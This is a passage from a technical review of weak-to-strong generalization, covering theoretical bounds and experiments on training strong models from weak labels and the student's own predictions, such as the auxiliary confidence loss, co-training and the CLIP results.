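Some theorists replace the missing true labels with assumptions about where each source's errors come from. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, assume that a language model first infers a hidden concept, such as which persona to adopt, and then answers accordingly. The pretrained student knows how to answer under each concept but gives the concepts the wrong weights. The weak supervisor has the right weights but gives distorted answers. The answers that a student should learn follow

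q(y | x) = Σ_k q(k | x) p(y | x, k),

where x is the question, y the answer and k the concept. In this account, q(k | x) has to come from the supervisor and p(y | x, k) from the student.

Their Proposition 3.1 concerns a model fitted to both sources at once with squared error. Completing the square turns the two losses into a single loss on a weighted average, so this is training on a mixed target. If b_s is the bias of the student's original answer and b_w the bias of the weak label, then with unlimited data the fitted model's error on a question approaches

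αb_s + (1 − α)b_w.

More data does not remove this error. If the correct probability is 0.9, the prompted prediction is 0.7 and the weak label is 0.6, every blend falls between 0.6 and 0.7.

The published proposition gives a lower bound on the mean squared error, but its expansion of the square leaves one coefficient unsquared and omits a factor of two in the cross term. As a result, it misses the case where biases in opposite directions cancel. If the correct probability is 0.8, the prediction 0.9 and the weak label 0.6, a blend with weight α = 2/3 on the prediction is exactly right. But on another question with a correct probability of 0.3, a prediction of 0.2 and a weak label of 0.6, the right weight is 3/4. A single α removes the error on every question only if the ratio between the two biases stays the same.

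A biased probability can still give the right class. In the example, the true probability is 0.9 and the blend lies between 0.6 and 0.7, so the student would still choose the correct answer. The proposition is therefore a stronger objection to blending when the probabilities themselves matter, as in a reward model, than when only the winning answer counts.

Proposition 3.2 deals with relabelling. Instead of averaging the sources, a researcher puts weakly labelled examples in the student's prompt and asks it to answer again. The examples help the student infer the right concept, but it sometimes infers the wrong one. The new answers follow the same formula as the ideal ones, except that q(k | x) becomes

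Σ_k′ q(k′ | x) P(k | x, k′),

where P(k | x, k′) is the chance that the student infers concept k when the examples came from k′. If the right persona is always "polite expert" and the student recognises it 90% of the time, one new label in ten comes from another persona, however many questions it relabels.

The confusion can be small if the concepts are easy to tell apart. For one form of relabelling, Somerstep and colleagues show that the weight on a wrong concept falls exponentially with the squared distance between the weak answers typical of the two concepts. More examples in the prompt could also help if the weak labels fit the right concept better than its rivals. If the supervisor's distortion makes the labels fit a wrong concept better, more examples could increase the confusion.

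Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that does converge to the truth, based on separating the mixtures (a kind of deconvolution):

1. Fit a mixture model to the student's original answers to find the concepts and how it answers under each.
2. Fit another mixture model to the weak labels to find how often each concept should apply.
3. Match each concept in the weak labels to the closest one in the student's answers.
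4. Combine the supervisor's concept frequencies with the student's answers.

Somerstep and colleagues call the procedure idealised and possibly impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning. It requires the student to answer correctly once the concept is right. If prompting biased the student towards the answer "A" under every concept, this requirement would fail and the procedure would copy the bias. The supervisor's distortion must also be small compared with the distance between concepts. For example, "choose the more helpful reply" and "choose the longer reply" give the same answer on many chat pairs, so an imperfect supervisor could easily cause a mismatch in the third step.

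Binary answers add a further difficulty. Mixing a 90% chance of "A" with a 30% chance of "A" produces another probability, so one answer distribution doesn't reveal which concepts went into it. The fitting steps have to separate concepts by how answers vary across questions, which requires assuming the right mathematical form for that variation. For one model of language, the proof also requires each hidden state to have special tokens that only it can produce. Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge that this is a fairly strong condition.

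They tested a simplified version by having GPT-4o-mini learn a persona from smaller models' answers. They clustered the strong model's own answers, picked the cluster closest to the weak labels, and fine-tuned on it. Training directly on the weak labels reduced accuracy, and relabelling preserved accuracy but only partly transferred the persona. The clustering method preserved accuracy and transferred the persona. But they had assumed from the start that the strong model's answers mixed a desirable and an undesirable persona, as the method requires. Preferences between chat replies are unlikely to form such distinct groups.

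### How weak labels alone can correct errors

A student can sometimes correct its supervisor with α = 0. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) study this effect, called pseudolabel correction, in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They argue that if a student gives the same answer to most neighbouring questions, such as paraphrases, copying a wrong label will also make it contradict the correct labels on nearby questions. The student then disagrees with more labels than if it had ignored the mistake.

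The argument works only if correctly and incorrectly labelled questions are close enough together. Lang and colleagues express this as an expansion condition. Take any large enough set of correctly labelled questions that the student gets right and answers consistently across neighbours. If the set makes up a share u of all correctly labelled questions, its neighbours must include more than cu of the incorrectly labelled ones. A larger c means that the errors are better mixed with correct labels. Within a class whose weak error rate is e, and for a student that answers all neighbours consistently, their bound is

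true error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + e(1 − 3c/2).

If the supervisor's error rate e is 25% and c = 0.8, a student that disagrees with 20% of the weak labels has a true error of at most 15%. The theorem requires e to be below one half in every class and the student to fit the weak labels reasonably well. The full version adds a penalty for questions on which the student is inconsistent.

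Lang and colleagues checked the expansion condition on film reviews, using a very crude supervisor that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise left it unlabelled. The student was a linear classifier on top of pretrained sentence representations. On negative reviews, measured expansion was 0.85, and the student cut the error from 11% to 4%. On positive reviews, expansion was only 0.50, and the error rose slightly, from 33% to 35%. The student therefore reduced the error only where expansion was high, though these are its worst results across five runs. A student that sees only word counts could learn the supervisor's rule exactly and repeat all its errors.

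Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, trace expansion to "overlap" examples, which contain both easy patterns that the weak model recognises and harder patterns that only the strong model can use. The weak model labels these examples correctly from the easy patterns, and the strong model can learn the harder patterns from the labelled examples.

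Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, focus on the student's starting point. In their model, the true answer depends on a single direction in a high-dimensional space, which the student has to find. They represent pretraining by principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. This doesn't determine which end of the direction is positive, so they use the weak labels to choose.

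Without this start, the student fails in their setting even if it trains on true labels, because its random starting direction is almost unrelated to the right one. A student that starts close enough feels a pull towards the truth even when it trains on weak labels. At distance r from the true direction, the pull is at least

μr² − φr,

where μ measures how steeply the true loss rises and φ limits the gradient error caused by the supervisor. The guaranteed pull lasts while r is greater than φ/μ. After that, the supervisor's bias may be stronger. Their bound on the expected squared distance after T steps has the same pattern:

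(1 − κ)^T D₀ + [1 − (1 − κ)^T] D∞.

Here κ is a small rate, D₀ is the squared distance at the edge of the favourable region, and D∞ is the level that the bound approaches. D∞ includes a term 2φ²/μ² from the supervisor's bias, so the bound falls at first but then levels off.

Yao and colleagues saw this early gain and plateau in simulations, but after long training the error drifted back towards the supervisor's level. Models that started with a correlation of 0.7 or more with the true direction beat the supervisor, while those that started at 0.1 never did. The proof guarantees success only for models that start very close to the true direction, within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees in three examples, although simulations succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away.

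They then tested 154 saved checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, using chat comparisons and labels from models with about one billion parameters. Roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints did not benefit from weak supervision. Performance rose in later checkpoints and then levelled off. For Pythia on harmlessness comparisons, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the model's internal representations explained about 90% of the variation in weak-to-strong performance. This supports the idea that pretraining supplies the useful features, but not the much stronger assumption that pretraining works like principal component analysis.

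### The best weight under label noise

Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, study the same kind of retraining as Dang and colleagues. They call the model first fitted to the noisy labels the teacher, and prove that the best weight on its predictions increases with the amount of label noise.

The reason is visible in ridge regression with a single coefficient. Suppose the first fit shrinks the noisy estimate to one half, and retraining entirely on the fitted predictions halves it again. Let θ be the squared true coefficient and g the variance of the noise in the unshrunk estimate. The best overall shrinkage factor is θ/(θ + g), which corresponds to

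α* = 2(g − θ)/(g + θ).

If g = θ, the first fit is already right and α* is 0. At g = 3θ, the estimate should shrink to one quarter, so α* is 1. At g = 7θ, it should shrink to one eighth, and α* is 1.5. With several coefficients, the formula still balances reducing noise against shrinking the true signal.

Das and Sanghavi found weights above 1 useful in image classification too. They randomly corrupted half the labels in Caltech-256, an image dataset with 257 classes, and trained a classifier on features from a fixed pretrained network. The student's gain over the teacher was 5.2 points at α = 0.5, 8.5 at α = 1 and 10.0 at α = 1.5. With clean labels, training only on the teacher's predictions brought no gain.

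They also prove that in one binary classification setting, with between 37.5% and 46.1% of labels flipped, a student trained only on the teacher's soft predictions reaches 100% accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy is just the share of labels left unflipped. The proof assumes random flips, the same similarity between every pair of examples in a class, and no similarity between classes. On the flipped examples, the teacher's probabilities are already part of the way towards the correct class, and training the student raises the correct class's probability above one half.

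These weights don't carry over to a prompted student. A weight above 1 helps by subtracting noise that the teacher learned from the labels, but the prompted student's predictions are recorded before training, so they contain none of that noise. With hard labels from both sources, the best weight is the share of disagreements on which the student is right, which can't exceed 1. Noisier weak labels will usually raise this share, but they don't correct a bias in the prompt.

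### Why the theorems reach different conclusions

Somerstep and colleagues prove that training on weak labels fails, while Lang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues prove that it can succeed. The results differ partly because Somerstep and colleagues require the student to converge to the truth with unlimited data, whereas the other two groups only require it to beat its supervisor. A student that reaches 85% accuracy with a 75% accurate supervisor has beaten it but may never converge to the truth. The plateau in Yao and colleagues' bound is compatible with the failure Somerstep and colleagues describe.

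The theorems also differ on whether the student can fit the supervisor's errors. Lang and colleagues assume it can't fit them without getting correctly labelled neighbours wrong. In Das and Sanghavi's analysis, random noise partly averages out across similar examples. In Somerstep and colleagues' regression result, the student can fit the biased average, so nothing removes the bias. A supervisor that always prefers the longer reply is closer to this last case if the student can easily represent length.

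None of the positive results directly covers a blend with prompted predictions, but Lang and colleagues' theorem applies to hard labels from any fixed source, including rounded blends. It suggests that more accurate labels aren't always enough. Suppose overrides reduce the label error in a class from 25% to 20%, but replace scattered supervisor errors with a prompt bias that affects whole groups of similar questions, lowering c from 0.8 to 0.2. For a consistent student that disagrees with 20% of its training labels, the theorem's upper bound on true error rises from 15% to 34%.

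Those are upper limits, so the actual error could move the other way. But Li and Cai calculate the error exactly in an example of the same problem, using linear students trained with squared loss. In two cases, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student can't represent the largest error in the first case, so it filters that error out, but in the second case it learns the largest error. A prompt bias is likely to resemble the second case, because the student's own features produced it.

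## Experiments in which the student's current predictions overrule weak labels

The longest line of experiments on overruling weak labels uses training targets that change as the student learns. Results range from a very large gain in OpenAI's original study to losses of more than ten points on some image datasets.

### Early tests on images

Reed and colleagues ran their first test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They applied one random permutation of the ten labels to a varying share of the training examples, so every corrupted 3 might be labeled 7. These consistent errors are more like a weak supervisor's than uniform noise is. They trained a small network on the noisy labels, then continued training with its own predictions mixed into the target. The best weight on the predictions was α = 0.2 for hard targets and 0.05 for soft ones.

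Hard targets gave much better accuracy than the noisy labels alone. Soft targets helped somewhat at high noise levels but were only slightly better overall. A third method, which estimated how often each digit received each wrong label, did best, but hard targets came close without needing that estimate.

The methods ranked similarly on emotion recognition, where the labels are subjective. In the Toronto Faces Database, 4,178 images are labeled with one of seven emotions. Accuracy was 85.3% with ordinary training, 85.6% with soft targets and 86.8% with hard targets.

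Reed and colleagues do not explain why hard targets did better, but the algebra of the two losses suggests a reason. Suppose 40% of the 3s are labeled 7, and the network cannot tell the mislabeled images from the others. It then fits the average label, which is 0.60 for "3" and 0.40 for "7". A hard target with α = 0.2 adds weight to the network's current prediction, "3", on all of these images. This raises the average for "3" to 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 = 0.68, so its margin over "7" grows from 0.20 to 0.36. A soft target with α = 0.05 raises the network's probability for "3" only to about 0.605, and even α = 0.2 would raise it only to 0.63. If more than half the 3s were labeled 7, the network would instead predict "7", and hard targets would strengthen the error.

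Soft and hard targets gave much closer results on a task with missing labels. In a set of ImageNet photographs, annotators had marked only some of the people, so ordinary training penalised the network for finding the others. Average precision, which summarises how well the network finds people without false alarms, rose from 30.9% to 43.6% with soft targets and 44.6% with hard ones. However, an existing rule that left the four most confident detections out of the loss reached 44.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from no longer penalising the network for finding people the annotators had missed, and using its own predictions as labels added little. When Reed and colleagues trained a network to detect 200 kinds of object, hard targets raised mean average precision only from 39.8% to 40.3%.

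### How the auxiliary confidence loss works

Burns and colleagues brought hard moving targets into weak-to-strong training as the auxiliary confidence loss. For a yes-or-no task, each training step goes as follows:

1. The student gives its current probability of "yes" for each of the 32 questions in a batch.
2. The program takes the median of these probabilities as a threshold.
3. Each question above the threshold gets a self-label of 1, and the rest get 0.
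4. The program averages the self-label with the supervisor's soft label, giving the self-label a weight of α.
5. The student takes one gradient step towards this target. The next batch starts from the updated student.

Because α rises gradually from zero, the weak labels dominate the early steps.

Because the threshold is the batch median, a self-label depends on how the student ranks a question within the batch. Suppose a batch has probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would label all four "yes", but the median is 0.65, so the first two become "no". A uniform tilt towards "yes", which a badly worded prompt might cause, doesn't affect these self-labels because it doesn't change the ranking. The median threshold also stops the student from lowering its loss by giving the same answer to everything.

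The rule causes some labeling errors because a random batch from a balanced dataset rarely contains exactly 16 questions whose correct answer is "yes". Even a student that ranked every question perfectly would get an average of about two of its 32 self-labels wrong. The threshold also has to reflect the true class proportions, which is harder when the classes are unbalanced. Burns and colleagues found that balancing made little difference for most models and datasets, but helped significantly in a few settings.

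### The gain on language tasks

OpenAI tested the loss on 22 language datasets covering subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the entire gap.

Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with plain weak-label training. The loss also helped little or hurt performance on some datasets where the supervisor was nearly as strong as the student, or where larger models did worse even with true labels.

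Two further measurements support the idea that the loss helps the student disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong. Students trained with the loss copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful settings, they also agreed with the true answers more often than with the weak labels used to train them.

Burns and colleagues also measured overfitting when the gap between supervisor and student was large. They compared stopping training when the student agreed best with held-out weak labels to stopping when it was most accurate, which requires true labels. Stopping at peak accuracy instead raised PGR by about 15 points in plain training, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss, so the loss had prevented much of the damage that weak labels do late in training. Preventing this damage probably explains only part of the loss's benefit, because 15 points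 is far less than the full rise in PGR from 25% to nearly 80%.

### Planted errors

Burns and colleagues also tested how much the type of supervisor error matters. They began with plain training of linear classifiers on SciQ, a set of science questions, using features from a mid-sized language model. The supervisor could use only the first few features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor's labels. When they instead trained the student on true labels flipped at random, with the same error rate, it became much more accurate than its labels.

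One experiment combined systematic and random errors to separate their effects. The team took labels from a classifier that used 300 features, then flipped some of the labels at random. The student recovered roughly the accuracy of the 300-feature classifier. It had averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

The next test used several sets of weak labels with identical accuracy to fine-tune language models. One set came from a real weak model. In the others, the errors fell on random questions, the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions on which the ceiling model was least confident, or the questions it answered correctly with most confidence. Results varied widely between sets. Students quickly learned to copy errors on the longest questions, presumably because length is easy to represent. With a real weak model's errors, students often improved at first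 and then began to copy the errors. The confidence loss reduced this copying.

In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's opinion of the answer, so the student could match the weak labels by reading them. The average PGR was 0.002 with plain training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original questions. The uncertainty on the 0.046 was ±0.108, so the average gain may have been zero, although the loss clearly helped on several individual tasks.

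The training schedule probably explains this failure. Early in training, α is close to zero, so the student can learn the easiest rule that fits the weak labels, which here is to repeat the stated opinion. By the time its own predictions carry much weight, they agree with the supervisor. The confidence loss can preserve only disagreements that still exist at that point, so here the self-labels reinforce the copied mistakes.

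### Chess and reward modelling

OpenAI got its best results on chess and chat comparison with methods other than the confidence loss. In the chess task, the student has to write the best next move in a puzzle, so there are many possible answers and no natural way to divide a batch in half. In its review of OpenAI's results, EleutherAI describes the confidence loss as effective on language tasks with large models but not on chess.

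A chain of models of increasing size helped in chess. The weakest model supervised a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on through two intermediate models to the final student. Plain training recovered over 40% of the gap when the two models were close in size, but almost nothing when the supervisor was very small. Taking several small steps therefore worked better than taking one large one, especially for the largest students. The same chain gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on chat comparison.

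For chat comparison, the most effective change was to first train the student on the text of the conversations, without showing it which reply people preferred. This supposedly makes the relevant features easier for the student to represent when it later trains on the weak labels. It raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, and also stopping training at the ideal point brought PGR to about 30–40%.

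A confidence loss also had less to fix in this task. In plain training on chat comparisons, stopping at the ideal point raised PGR by only about 5 points, compared with 15 on the language benchmarks. If late copying of supervisor errors lowers the student's PGR by only 5 points, preventing it cannot close most of a 90-point gap.

### Replications with smaller language models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. They set α to 0.5 and used the median of the last 32 predictions as the threshold, because they processed one example at a time. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. They tested 25 datasets and dropped four on which every model was almost perfect.

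The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the remaining 21 datasets, but neither of two significance tests gave strong evidence of an effect. A paired t-test on the average gain gave p = .135, and a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the gains and losses, gave p = .079.

Those p-values are surprisingly high for a method that won 16 times out of 21. A test that counted only wins and losses would give p ≈ .013. The two tests behind those p-values also take the size of each difference into account, so some of the five losses must have been large compared with the usual gain. A developer without true labels would find it hard to manage this mix of frequent small gains and occasional larger losses. The datasets are also not fully independent, since two of them are versions of SciQ.

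EleutherAI tried two related losses, an entropy penalty and a loss that trained only on questions the student was still unsure about. Neither was convincingly better than plain training.

They also ran two rounds of relabelling, in which the trained student supplied the labels for a fresh copy of itself. Neither round brought a consistent improvement. A fresh copy that imitated the first student perfectly would only match it, while one that failed to learn some of its mistakes would be better. One possible reason for the lack of improvement is that the fresh copy has the same pretrained features as the first student, which makes that student's remaining errors easy to reproduce.

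EleutherAI attributes the small effect of the confidence loss mainly to model size. It assumed GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. By that estimate, an 8-billion-parameter student took roughly 1/60,000 of GPT-4's training compute, and OpenAI's results show little effect from the loss in that range. EleutherAI also suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything such a model knows about these tasks.

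Yao and colleagues, who compared the two directions of KL divergence, also tried the confidence loss with GPT-2 models judging which of two replies was less harmful, and it improved the students slightly. They used α = 0.2 to limit the instability that self-labels can cause in small batches, since theirs had only 16 examples. With a threshold near 0.5, that weight lets a student keep its disagreement only if the supervisor is nearly undecided, with a probability between 0.375 and 0.625, so a slight gain is about what one would expect.

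*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer benefit at a similar scale. The student, Qwen-7B, was trained separately with each of five supervisors of around one billion parameters. On SciQ, the loss improved accuracy with all five supervisors, by 0.6 to 3.4 points, and the range of PGR rose from 0.42–0.60 to 0.51–0.71.

The same confidence loss mostly lowered scores on slot filling, in which a model reads a request and writes out details such as a restaurant's name. With Llama-2-7B as the student, scores fell by 0.6 to 1.4 points with four of the five supervisors. The score rose by 3.6 points with the fifth, but scores from plain training with that supervisor varied so much between random seeds that the gain is hard to interpret. In one case, the student did no better than its supervisor after plain training, and did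 worse than the supervisor when trained with the confidence loss.

Cui and colleagues then trained on all five supervisors together. When they simply averaged the five losses, the confidence loss raised PGR on SciQ from 0.64 to 0.75 but lowered it on slot filling from 0.61 to 0.33. They also tried a Bayesian method that estimates the spread of opinion behind the five labels. With this method, adding the student's predictions raised PGR on both tasks, from 0.63 to 0.83 on SciQ and from 0.63 to 0.67 on slot filling. The student's answers seem safer to use when the loss also represents how uncertain the labels are.

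### Vision-language models

In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested the loss with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. Smaller image classifiers supervised it on DomainNet, which has images of 345 kinds of object in six visual styles. The researchers adapted CLIP either by training a new classifier on its image features or by keeping the object names in a text prompt and learning the rest of the prompt.

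The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Style | Weak supervisor | New classifier, plain | New classifier, confidence loss | Learned prompt, plain | Learned prompt, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 67.2 | 67.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 | 69.2 |
| Infograph | 31.7 | 30.6 | 18.4 | 29.3 | 21.0 |
| Painting | 67.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 | 62.7 | 68.6 |
| Quickdraw | 46.7 | 45.6 | 30.6 | 44.8 | 43.6 |
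| Real | 85.1 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 81.2 | 83.9 |
| Sketch | 52.3 | 55.3 | 56.8 | 52.5 | 58.5 |
| Average | 58.5 | 57.7 | 54.0 | 55.4 | 57.5 |

Although the averages don't show it, the loss helped in every style where plain training classified more than half the images correctly and hurt in the two where it classified fewer than half. This makes sense for hard self-labels, because a student with about 30% accuracy on Infograph adds a wrong class to its training target about 70% of the time. The supervisor is usually wrong there too, and with 345 classes the two can easily choose different wrong classes.

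Other tests in the same work mostly fit this pattern. On OfficeHome, where plain training already classified at least 60% of images correctly in every style, the loss raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 70.2% with a new classifier and from 70.1% to 72.4% with a learned prompt. When Li and colleagues used BLIP, another vision-language model, the loss again lowered accuracy on Infograph with both methods and on Quickdraw with a new classifier. The exception was Quickdraw with a learned prompt, where accuracy rose from 39.9% to 41.9%.

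Part of the gain in the better styles may have little to do with the student's own predictions. Plain training in these experiments labeled each image with a single class from the supervisor. Training the new classifier on the supervisor's full probabilities instead, without any self-labels, averaged 61.1%. That was better than the confidence loss, and slightly better than a version that adjusts its weight to the student's confidence on each image, which averaged 60.7%. Soft weak labels alone are therefore an important baseline for any blend.

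### Video and newer reward models

A student can also beat its supervisor on unfamiliar data without using its own predictions. *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter video and language model on scores from smaller video-quality models. The student's ratings matched human ratings about as well as its supervisor's did on familiar kinds of video, and noticeably better on unfamiliar kinds, such as gaming footage. One supervisor's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.49 with human ratings, while its student's reached 0.54 after training on 27,000 videos and 0.55 after 200,000.

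Cao and colleagues then built a larger system in which each trained student supervised the next. This resembles EleutherAI's relabelling test, but the system also used several kinds of supervisor and focused each round on difficult videos. It achieved the best results to date on their benchmarks. Because the system combined these changes, its results do not show that relabelling alone would help.

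The results for chat comparison are less encouraging. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models using two pairs of models, with Llama-3.2-1B supervising Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B supervising Qwen3-8B. They used six collections of human preferences, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each student on one collection and tested it on that collection and the others of the same kind.

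Like plain training, the confidence loss could do well on the collection used for training but gave unstable results on the others. After training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety comparisons, the student with the confidence loss had a PGR of 1,537.5%, which is so large only because the supervisor was almost as accurate as the ceiling model. On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the same student was 0.39 points less accurate than its supervisor.

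Le and colleagues had more success using a frozen copy of the pretrained student as a fixed reference point. They penalised the new student when its internal representations of a reply moved too far from the copy's. This method was the best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons of improvement and transfer. It leaves the weak label unchanged and is meant to preserve the features behind the student's knowledge, whatever answer the student currently predicts. However, one Qwen student improved on its training collection but was 2.6 points less accurate than its supervisor on another.

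### Why the results disagree

The most obvious explanation is the gap in capability between student and supervisor. OpenAI's gain was largest when this gap was largest, and the later tests could not reproduce that condition because their language-model students had no more than about eight billion parameters. A larger gap should also help in principle, because a much stronger student is more likely to be right when it disagrees with its supervisor.

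But OpenAI's results do not isolate the effect of the gap, because the largest students also used a higher mixing weight, with α rising to 0.75 instead of 0.5. The higher weight by itself makes it easier for a student to keep its answer when a confident supervisor disagrees. Separating the two effects would require training the largest students at 0.5 or the smaller ones at 0.75. The gap also does not explain why Cui and colleagues saw consistent gains on SciQ with a seven-billion-parameter student, or why the same CLIP model gained on sketches and lost on infographics.

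The quality of the student's initial predictions explains more of this variation. On OpenAI's language tasks, those predictions drew on what the student had learned in pretraining, but its initial scores for chat replies were arbitrary. By the end of the warm-up, the information about reply quality in those scores came mostly from the weak labels.

The CLIP results are consistent with this. A learned prompt contains the names of the objects, so the student can use what CLIP learned about them in pretraining, while a new classifier has to learn the classes from the supervisor's labels. On Quickdraw, the confidence loss lowered performance by 15.0 points with a new classifier but only 1.2 with a learned prompt. On Infograph, it lowered performance by 12.2 and 8.3 points, respectively. The two methods also train different numbers of parameters, so the comparison is only suggestive.

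The type of task matters partly because it changes what a self-label contains. In a balanced yes-or-no task, the median threshold removes any uniform bias toward one answer, and if the supervisor is wrong, the other answer must be right. Neither is true when a model writes a chess move or fills in a restaurant's name. A written answer can also span several tokens, and a mistake in one changes the context for the rest. These differences may explain why the same loss helped on SciQ and hurt on slot filling, though the student model and the amount of training data also differed between those tests.

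Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, and checked results against true labels many times. They kept their largest model and about half the language tasks out of this process, so the headline result is unlikely to be just a product of tuning. But a developer with only weak labels could not tune a method this way. Choosing α by agreement with held-out weak labels would tend to favour small values, because each weak label the student correctly overrides would count as an error.

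EleutherAI conclude that any such method needs a check against labels more reliable than the supervisor's. A small set of such labels can catch the worst failures. About 100 correctly labelled images would be enough to put the 12-point loss on Infograph two standard errors from zero, even if the two students' mistakes were unrelated. Confirming the 1.5-point gain on Sketch would take more than 8,000 images under the same assumption.

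## Experiments that combine weak labels with prompted predictions

The self-labels in those experiments came from a student that had already begun to learn from its supervisor. If researchers instead prompt the student before training, the weak labels cannot influence its answers, so the two sources are more likely to contain different errors. Methods that use these answers differ mainly in how they decide which source to trust on each question.

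### Several prompts in place of one

Researchers were training models on prompted answers before the weak-to-strong setup existed. In *Language Models in the Loop*, Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022) treated a prompted model as a collection of unreliable labellers. To find spam among YouTube comments, they asked it ten narrow questions, such as whether a comment asks the reader to do something. A "yes" to that question counted as a vote for spam and a "no" as an abstention, because plenty of spam makes no request. A statistical model then estimated each question's reliability from how the votes agreed and combined them into soft labels, which the researchers used to train a small classifier.

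With T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model tuned to follow prompts, the classifier's accuracy on YouTube comments was 92.0% when the model was asked the ten narrow questions and 58.7% when it was asked directly whether a comment was spam. The other two tasks used F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms. The narrow questions raised F1 from 83.2 to 91.8 on spam text messages, and from 41.5 to 62.9 on deciding whether a text describes two people as married. Three versions of GPT-3 also did better on YouTube comments with the narrow questions, but worse in four of the six comparisons on the other two tasks.

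One likely reason for the difference is that T0++ made fewer shared mistakes across questions. One of the GPT-3 models gave strongly correlated answers, so its extra votes added little. The questions also contain an expert's knowledge of what spam looks like on a particular site, so part of the gain came from a person telling the model what to look for.

Smith and colleagues also tried to correct each prompt's bias. They gave the model blank inputs such as "N/A", recorded which answer it favoured, and rescaled its later probabilities to compensate. With T0++, this raised F1 on the marriage task from 44.9 to 62.9 but lowered accuracy on YouTube comments from 95.4% to 92.0%. Blank inputs can reveal a general preference for "yes" but not a bias that depends on the input, such as a tendency to answer "yes" for long comments.

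### Models that label for each other

Instead of fixing the prompted labels before training, Lang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models*, let a second model help to correct them. They paired a large prompted model with DeBERTa-large, a much smaller language model that they trained as a classifier. The procedure runs for five rounds:

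1. The prompted model labels the unlabelled data.
2. The half of the data with the most trustworthy labels becomes DeBERTa's training set.
3. DeBERTa relabels the data, and its most trustworthy labels become training data for the prompted side.
4. The next round begins with a slightly larger share of the data.

The researchers could not change GPT-3's weights, so they trained only a small model that rescales and combines its answers to four prompts. On CB, a three-way test of whether a speaker is committed to a statement, co-training raised the accuracy of the combined answers from 76.8% to 83.5%, and DeBERTa finished at 86.2%. The combined answers improved less on two other tasks, by one or two points.

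They had more control over T0-3B, a smaller relative of T0++. They kept its weights fixed and trained a "soft prompt", a short sequence of vectors placed before each input. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 87.0%, close to the 90.6% the same method reached with true labels. The selection step helped a lot here because the first batch of labels it chose was 90% accurate.

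On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 56.4% to 49.1%. The models were training each other on labels that contained almost no information, even though the starting accuracy looks slightly better than guessing. Lang and colleagues measured the errors in each class separately, then added the share of true "no" questions labelled "yes" to the share of true "yes" questions labelled "no". A coin flip gives a total of 1, and the theory of co-training requires less than 1. The total was 0.93 in DeBERTa's first selection and 0.98 in T0's next one. The amount of data needed grows with 1/(1 − total), so this factor rose from about 14 to 50.

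Accurate initial labels don't guarantee good results either. On CB, T0's first prompted labels had a total noise of only 0.21, and DeBERTa's first selection was 98% accurate. But the dataset has just 250 training examples, and T0's soft prompt overfitted the 112 it received. Its confident labels then became less accurate, and the two models ended up making almost identical predictions, so neither could correct the other.

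Rahman and Caragea (2025), in *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*, train two small classifiers on labels from a prompted large language model and try to keep the classifiers different by weighting the labels differently for each. Each classifier first trains on half of a small set of true labels. The method then tracks, for each classifier and example, the average probability the classifier has given to the prompted label (c) and how much that probability has varied during training (v). The first classifier's values give the example a weight of c + v in the second's loss, and the second's values give it a weight of c − v in the first's. If both classifiers have c = 0.5 and v = 0.4 for a doubtful example, it gets a weight of 0.9 in one loss and 0.1 in the other.

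This method keeps every prompted label and changes only its influence. On four of five text classification datasets, it beat the language models that supplied the labels. It uses true labels at both the start and the end of training, since each classifier finishes with more training on its half of the labelled set. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses agreement among several labellers to choose which steps of biological reasoning to train on.

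### Weak labels inside the prompt

The student can also receive the weak labels and make its own prediction in a single step. In its 2023 experiments, OpenAI put five examples labelled by the weak supervisor into the student's prompt and then asked it a new question. This design has no mixing weight, so how much the examples change the answer depends on how the student interprets them.

Averaged over seven language tasks, training on the blend worked poorly for smaller students, but for the largest ones it matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the auxiliary confidence loss still generally did better.

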